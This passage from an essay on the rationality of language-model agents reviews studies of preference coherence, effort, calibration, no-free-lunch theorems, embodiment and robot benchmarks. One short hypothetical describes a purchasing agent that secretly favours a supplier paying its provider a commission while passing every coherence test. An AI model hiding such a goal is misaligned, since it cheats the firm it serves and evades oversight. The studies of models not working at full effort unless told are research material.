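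Researchers wrote three better and three worse versions of each of 100 statements from *Utility Engineering*, making seven versions including the original. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison with one of these other statements if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Sixteen model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of the comparisons on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent, and a GLM-4.5 model without the later stages of training did worst, at 10.1 per cent. The instruction-trained models could nearly always identify the better of two versions when they saw them side by side, so they had not simply misunderstood the versions.

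Larger models did not clearly do better. GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 per cent with reasoning, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 per cent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The models did best on statements about the survival of living things and worst on statements about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements about religion and personal freedom in their training data.

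This test is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. If a model chose one version 11 times out of 20 and a better one 10 times, it would fail the whole comparison. Ajayi and colleagues found that the closest-fitting curve that never falls matched the models' choices well, so many of the failures were probably small. But a model that always picked whichever option came first would choose every version half the time and pass every comparison. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one step to the next, which may have helped its score.

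The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Language models' choices follow a broad ranking, and larger models follow it more closely on the kind of question researchers used to fit it. But the ranking is too rough to predict reliably what a model will choose when someone alters an option slightly.

### Do preferences affect effort?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to rank outcomes for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices.

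They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. In each pair of entries, one was for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was for.

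The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. But when Zhou and Ackerman told the models to try as hard as they could, the resulting entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it.

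Telling the models to try harder improved their entries, which shows that they had not been working at full effort. This rules out the explanation that their entries for pandas and for something less important were equally good because a model that cares about outcomes would do its best for any good cause. The models also did no better work for a preferred outcome than when no outcome was at stake.

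*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the work, concludes that preferences found by making a model choose between two options at a time are probably not a safety concern. A reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the models wrote worse entries when the prize was harmful, such as funding for biological weapons, even though the rest of the scenario was the same. The models also rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This answers the objection fairly well, but developers train models specifically to avoid helping with weapons, so the models might react to such a prize even if they didn't believe it was real.

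The larger problem with the conclusion is that preferences can affect behaviour without affecting effort. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated their motivation for various tasks, then chose one of two tasks and carried it out. In separate conversations, models rated the tasks they consistently chose 12 points higher on average than the alternatives. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. A purchasing agent mostly makes choices, so a preference that affected only those choices could still lead it to order from the wrong supplier.

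### Do models act on their own beliefs?

An agent could have coherent beliefs and coherent preferences but fail to combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts. A model gained 1 dollar for each accepted contract it completed and lost 1 dollar for each one it failed. Before each decision, it stated its probability of success. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them.

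All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly what expected utility theory would recommend given the probabilities they stated. For example, a model might gain a dollar if it succeeds at a task and lose a dollar if it fails. If it estimates its chance of success at 0.7, its expected gain from accepting the task is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 dollars, so it should accept. But if its real chance is 0.5, it will gain nothing on average. A firm that wanted better decisions from this model would have to correct the model's estimates of its own ability, because the way it chooses is already sound.

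Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many. But Sonnet 3.5's stated confidence fell much less than the share of contracts it accepted. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as a strong dislike of risk. The model may instead have learned to discount its own stated confidence. Both explanations predict the same decisions here, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

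In another experiment, the models repeatedly stated their confidence while working on long programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. In the contract test, the researchers switched off reasoning so that the models could not solve the tasks before deciding.

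Andrews describes less favourable evidence from Yamin and colleagues, who found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. Andrews recommends a test that doesn't require stated probabilities. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved which sets of investment choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function that never favours risk.

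For example, suppose the purchasing agent can buy two kinds of ticket, one that pays 6 if B is on time and one that pays 6 if B is late:

| | Price of an on-time ticket | Price of a late ticket | On-time tickets bought | Late tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Second purchase | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the agent spent 18 on its second purchase and could not have afforded the first combination, which would then have cost 21. But they do not fit expected utility theory, under which an agent buys tickets until the value of one more of each kind is in proportion to its price. With six on-time tickets and one late one, another on-time ticket should be worth less, relative to a late one, than with four and two. Yet the agent bought six on-time tickets when they cost twice as much as late ones, and four when the prices were equal.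 No fixed probability of late delivery can explain this unless the agent is risk-seeking. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test to a language model.

### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using such tests in training as well as in evaluation. A developer would generate many related questions, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for inconsistency. For beliefs, the penalty could be the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. A second model could look for questions likely to expose contradictions, and the developer could reword each question to catch answers that depend on phrasing. The questions could even be about events years away.

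There is some evidence that training can help. Andrews cites one study in which models that learned to imitate Bayesian updating also did better on new tasks, and another in which training models to forecast accurately made them more coherent, although their developers had not aimed for this. But a penalty for incoherence could not replace training for accuracy. A model would always avoid the penalty if it gave each of the four ranges of stock returns a probability of 0.25, whatever the stock, or, in Andrews and Sarkar's example, if it were certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent.

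Developers can still learn from incoherence, since at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong. Reason and colleagues call it "a warning rather than a verdict". They studied models that decide which data to collect next, and found that incoherence often changed which data a model chose, but how much worse a different choice was depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

Coherence also does not make an agent's goals good ones. A purchasing agent that secretly favoured B because B paid its provider a commission could pass every test in this section. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure the opposite problem, in which a model has the right values but acts on them badly. They define a model's "rational value risk" as

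E[U(best answers)] − E[U(the model's answers)],

where U is the utility function that the model is supposed to serve. If the purchasing agent should maximise expected profit but orders from A half the time, it earns 65 on average instead of 70, and its risk is 5.

Qian and He found such losses in every model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Training a model towards the desired values reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Longer reasoning also helped, with diminishing returns.

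The distinction is useful, but Qian and He's measurements do not isolate irrationality very well. For mathematics and programming, they assume that a rational model would answer every question correctly, so the risk is the model's error rate. Russell and Subramanian would not call a program irrational for failing a problem that no program on its machine could solve. For conversation, Qian and He use a stronger model's answers in place of the best ones, so the gap partly measures how much more capable that model is.

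### One model, many conversations

All these tests assume that the answers come from a single agent. This is doubtful for a language model, which can take on many different characters depending on the prompt. If one person thinks B has a 0.8 chance of being on time and another thinks it has a 0.3 chance of being late, a bettor could make a Dutch book against the pair because they disagree, even though neither person is irrational.

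Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions and checking for contradictions only within that role. This seems fair when the prompts ask for different characters. But different roles don't explain the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found, because they gave the model the same role and data each time and changed only the event. Filbry and colleagues suggest, more sympathetically, that the model is incoherent across separate conversations because it has no shared memory in which to keep its beliefs.

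For a firm, who pays for a model's contradictions matters more than whether the model is one agent or several. Suppose one copy of the purchasing agent pays 30 for insurance worth 100 if B is late, while another pays 80 for a contract worth 100 if B is on time. The firm has spent 110 to receive 100, even if each copy was perfectly coherent. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of an AI system's beliefs that persists across conversations. If both copies had looked up the same probability of 0.8 that B would be on time, the first would have paid no more than 20 for the insurance, and the firm would have broken even.

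## Can rationality be judged apart from the agent's situation?

The shared record of probabilities that would have saved the firm from paying 110 to receive 100 belongs to the language model's surroundings, along with the catalogue, the market and the rival sellers. Whether anyone can judge the agent without knowing these surroundings depends on whether they affect only how well it performs or also determine what counts as choosing well. Some theorists of embodied cognition go further and hold that bodily interaction with the surroundings is part of rationality itself.

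### The same model with a different memory

A tester can find out whether surroundings affect performance by keeping the model fixed and changing what it has to work with. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes such a test. The model played unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals it had to work out. In one set-up, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

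| Reasoning effort | Score with its own notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did about equally well at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. When it kept only notes, the low-effort runs scored 17.5 per cent and cost about 38,000 dollars, compared with 98.0 per cent and about 21,000 dollars when its reasoning was preserved. How much reasoning is worth paying for therefore depends on how much of it the model can keep.

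A low score here doesn't necessarily mean the player chose badly. A player that has lost its earlier reasoning has less to go on, and bounded optimality requires only the best that a machine with that memory can do. But the model chose what to write down, so some of the loss may come from poor note-taking. A tester could check by giving the notes to a second player. If the second player won, the notes were good enough and GPT-6 Astra had used them badly.

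Foster defines an agent by its goals, its means of generating policies, its memory and its interface with the environment. By this definition, ARC Prize compared two agents rather than one agent in two situations. The scores are the same under either description, but a firm that chooses a purchasing agent by the name of its model overlooks much of what it is buying.

Experiments with robots give similar results. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. On a set of ten tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 6 per cent of the time, but 32 per cent when it could move a cursor over the camera image and ask what was at that point and how far away it was. Adding a depth map to the image made little difference. In a separate navigation test with a four-legged robot, the same change helped one agent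 and hindered another. Replacing the forward camera with an outside view of the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

A Chinese press report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a smaller test in which a robot system run by GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its past actions, but in only two without one. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating a movement that did not work. The test covered only four layouts, but together with the larger tests it leaves little doubt that surroundings affect performance.

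### Why no rule wins in every market

It is harder to settle whether an agent's surroundings also set the standard for rationality. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to support the idea that they do. According to these theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't yet seen, if every possible problem counts equally.

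*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who tries to predict whether each day's oatmeal will be tasty. The example also works with a purchasing agent that predicts whether each of three deliveries will be on time (T) or late (L). Two simple rules both start by predicting T. After that, "repeat" predicts the previous delivery's result and "switch" predicts the opposite.

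| What happens | Correct predictions by "repeat" | Correct predictions by "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 1 |
| TTL | 2 | 2 |
| TLT | 1 | 3 |
| TLL | 2 | 2 |
| LTT | 1 | 1 |
| LTL | 0 | 2 |
| LLT | 1 | 1 |
| LLL | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each rule gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. All 128 possible rules for this problem have this same spread of results, because whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining cases continue with T and half with L.

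The tie disappears once some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose the first delivery is equally likely to be on time or late, and each later one matches the one before it with probability 0.8. "Repeat" then averages 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1 correct predictions, and "switch" averages 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. In a market where each result differs from the one before it with probability 0.8, the two averages are reversed.

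Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. He does not claim that all problems are equally likely. But knowing that some are more likely than others doesn't show which rule is better, because the unevenness might favour either one. Even choosing the method that predicted best on held-back test data requires some assumption about the world, since without one, choosing the method that predicted worst would do just as well.

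Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting every sequence equally amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. Under that assumption, after two deliveries on time, the third would still be as likely to be late as not. They think Wolpert needs to justify this assumption and has not done so. But they accept a weaker result, that for any method that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. This is enough to show that success is relative to an environment.

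### Weighting every possible world

One way around this is to score an agent in all environments at once. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does so by adding up the agent's results, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, ν) is the agent's expected reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the weight of that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights.

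The weights depend on which universal computer defines "simple". In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this choice can change the result almost completely. Their proof uses a prior they call dogmatic. For any policy a computer could follow, such as always ordering from supplier A, this prior can put most of the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the agent first departs from it. If this world has about 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture of worlds has the other 1 per cent, trying supplier B is worth at most about 0.01. An agent that gets a reward of 0.6 from ordering from A will therefore keep doing so.

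An agent that always orders from A can't discover its mistake by observation, because the punishing world and the ordinary mixture look exactly the same to it. So any such policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum under some choice of weights. An AIXI built with bad weights can also score close to the minimum when judged by different weights.

Dropping the weights on environments does not help. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Wherever another policy would act differently, some environment gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the other policy a reward of 0.

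This problem is worse for agents that act than for agents that only predict. When an agent only predicts a fixed sequence, changing the universal computer adds at most a constant number of errors, because the agent sees the outcomes whatever it predicts. An agent that acts sees only the results of what it tries. It could explore more, but Leike and Hutter point out that exploring thoroughly means taking actions the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

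The paper calls its bad priors unnatural, which seems right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The result therefore doesn't rule out a good general measure of intelligence, but anyone who proposes one has to defend its weights.

### What coherence leaves out

A tester can check whether an agent's answers are coherent without specifying the agent's environment. The purchasing agent's probabilities of 0.8 for "on time" and 0.3 for "late" conflict whatever B does, because they add up to more than 1. Test conditions can still affect the result, as when irrelevant remarks made one model's forecasts less coherent, but they don't change the standard.

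Because of this independence, coherence is weak evidence of success. Suppose one agent believes that each delivery matches the last with probability 0.8, and another believes that it differs with probability 0.8. Nobody could make a Dutch book against either, but in the market where results usually repeat, the first agent will make more than twice as many correct predictions. An agent that considers all eight sequences equally likely is also coherent, but no number of late deliveries would lead it to expect another.

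Checking an agent's coherence can therefore reveal a fault without any knowledge of the market. But judging whether a coherent agent's predictions are accurate requires comparing them with what suppliers actually do.

### How much structure real problems share

A decision theorist can accept all this and reply that real environments have a lot in common, so some policies will do well in many of them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) supports this reply with a proof that some methods beat others on average if simpler problems are given more weight. Wolpert answers that work of this kind merely assumes a particular set of weights.

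In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence for their assumption that real data is not typical of all possible data. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most one in 512 random strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, so if real data were typical, it would hardly ever compress. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in most of their datasets well below their original size.

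They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The tables have none of the spatial structure of a photograph, yet the networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. Apparently a preference for simple patterns is useful far beyond the problems a network was designed for.

This is good evidence against treating all problems alike, but published datasets may be more orderly than the problems a firm meets, because people tend to collect data where they hope to find a pattern. The experiments also concern prediction, whereas Leike and Hutter's difficulty arises when an agent's choices determine what it gets to see. Local knowledge is still useful even when problems share structure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by Hutter's universal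 agent, although a purpose-built driving system would do worse than that agent in environments unrelated to driving.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a way to judge methods without deciding what the whole world is like. Many learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model of what kinds of pattern to expect. We can judge such a method by whether it does as well as possible given the model. If a buyer assumes that delivery results usually repeat, we can tell that "switch" is a mistake before any parts arrive. We still need to know the market to decide whether that assumption was sensible.

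Berman and colleagues' experiments with a robot arm show that a rule's success can depend on its environment and that an agent can adapt. In one test, a program trained to control the arm proposed each movement, and a language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, every language model did worse than the program alone. Mythos Preview fell further below the program than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 did because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks, the program alone never succeeded, and only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of them.

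Neither following the advice nor overruling it was a good policy on both familiar and new tasks. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed the advice closely on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones, roughly as a decision theorist would recommend. Following the advice until it starts to fail is a single policy that suits both settings, provided the agent notices the failures in time to respond.

A larger version of this experiment could show how well such policies carry over to other environments. Researchers would randomly choose environments from those where agents will actually work and score the same policies in each. If the best policies in one market were usually among the best in the others, a developer could reasonably call a policy good without naming the market, but that judgment would mean little if the rankings often reversed.

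### Mathematics without a body

Viale and Gallagher hold that action is part of thinking, and that an explanation must cover the whole system of brain, body and environment. If rationality requires a body, it is surprising that systems without one can do so much.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", Zvi Mowshowitz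 reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A theorist of embodied cognition can reply that Claude learned from text written by people with bodies. Mathematicians draw diagrams, count on their fingers and talk about approaching a limit, so bodily experience may well have shaped the ideas Claude learned. That would help explain where Claude's ability came from, but it wouldn't show that Claude needs a body to use it, just as a student who learned algebra from a teacher can solve an equation without the teacher.

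A human also guided the proof, and an AI system working in Lean can act on its surroundings by submitting a step, reading the error message and trying again. If this counts as interaction, the proof is no evidence that an agent can reason well without interaction. It is still strong evidence that an agent can reason well without a body, since using a proof checker doesn't require touching or moving anything.

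The claim about embodied teachers is the hardest part of the reply to test. Researchers could train one system on ordinary text and another only on formal mathematics, starting from axioms and using no human descriptions of space or movement. If the second system never learned to choose good lines of proof, however much computing power it had, that would support the embodied theorists. If it did learn, they could no longer attribute its ability to the bodies of the people who wrote its training text.

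### Language models that control robots

A general language model can also learn to control a body that is new to it. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

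This result shows that a model doesn't need a lifetime in a body to start using one competently. But the model practised with the robot before the test, so some bodily interaction may still be necessary. A fairer test would give a second group of models the first group's notes and code but no practice. If the second group did equally well, that would suggest an agent can pass on the useful part of the experience in writing. The 39 failures prove little about the model's rationality, since a clumsy agent may still choose sensibly.

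Earlier and parallel work suggests that much of the difficulty lies in controlling the joints. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported that no model they tested could make a simulated humanoid of the same type stand up after a fall. Models did better when a trained program handled balance and movement. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT Astra a library of ready-made movements and a memory of where things were. The model then directed a real humanoid to tidy a kitchen it had never seen and fetch some medicine, with no further training. These were demonstrations, so they give no success rate.

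The model needed the movements and the memory, which some may see as support for the view that rationality belongs to the whole system. But the same model could also plan for a different robot or write a proof, which is hard to explain if the planning depends on one particular body.

In the Chinese tests, the leading language models beat a specialised robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at actions such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. At least in that case, the model lacked practical knowledge that a sentence could supply.

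### How much of the dispute is about a word

Dropping the word "rational" from a dispute can show whether people disagree about anything else. Suppose a buyer has good evidence that delivery results usually repeat, and so predicts that each result will match the last. The buyer then enters a new market where results usually alternate. A decision theorist may call the buyer's first predictions there rational but unlucky, while Todd and Gigerenzer may say that the rule is not rational in this market. Both would expect the rule to give an average of about 0.9 correct predictions over the first three deliveries, and both would advise the buyer to change it once the pattern became clear.

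How to judge rationality depends partly on what one wants to measure. A firm choosing an agent needs to know how well each candidate will do in the firm's own market. A developer looking for faults in an agent's reasoning should ask what the agent could have known, or the developer may try to fix an agent that reasoned well but was unlucky. Both can use the word "rational", as long as each says which standard a score reflects. Whichever standard they use, they need evidence to know how often a good policy in one market is also good in another.

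As Müller's distinction suggests, the claim about bodies can also be either a definition or a factual prediction. If a purchasing program bought as well as the best human buyers in every market, and someone still said it was not rational because it had no body, no experiment could change their mind, because they would be explaining how they use the word. But if they predicted that the program would choose cloth badly because it had never felt any, a firm could test this by giving it measurements of the cloth's weight, stretch and roughness and seeing whether it chose as well as a buyer who had handled the cloth.
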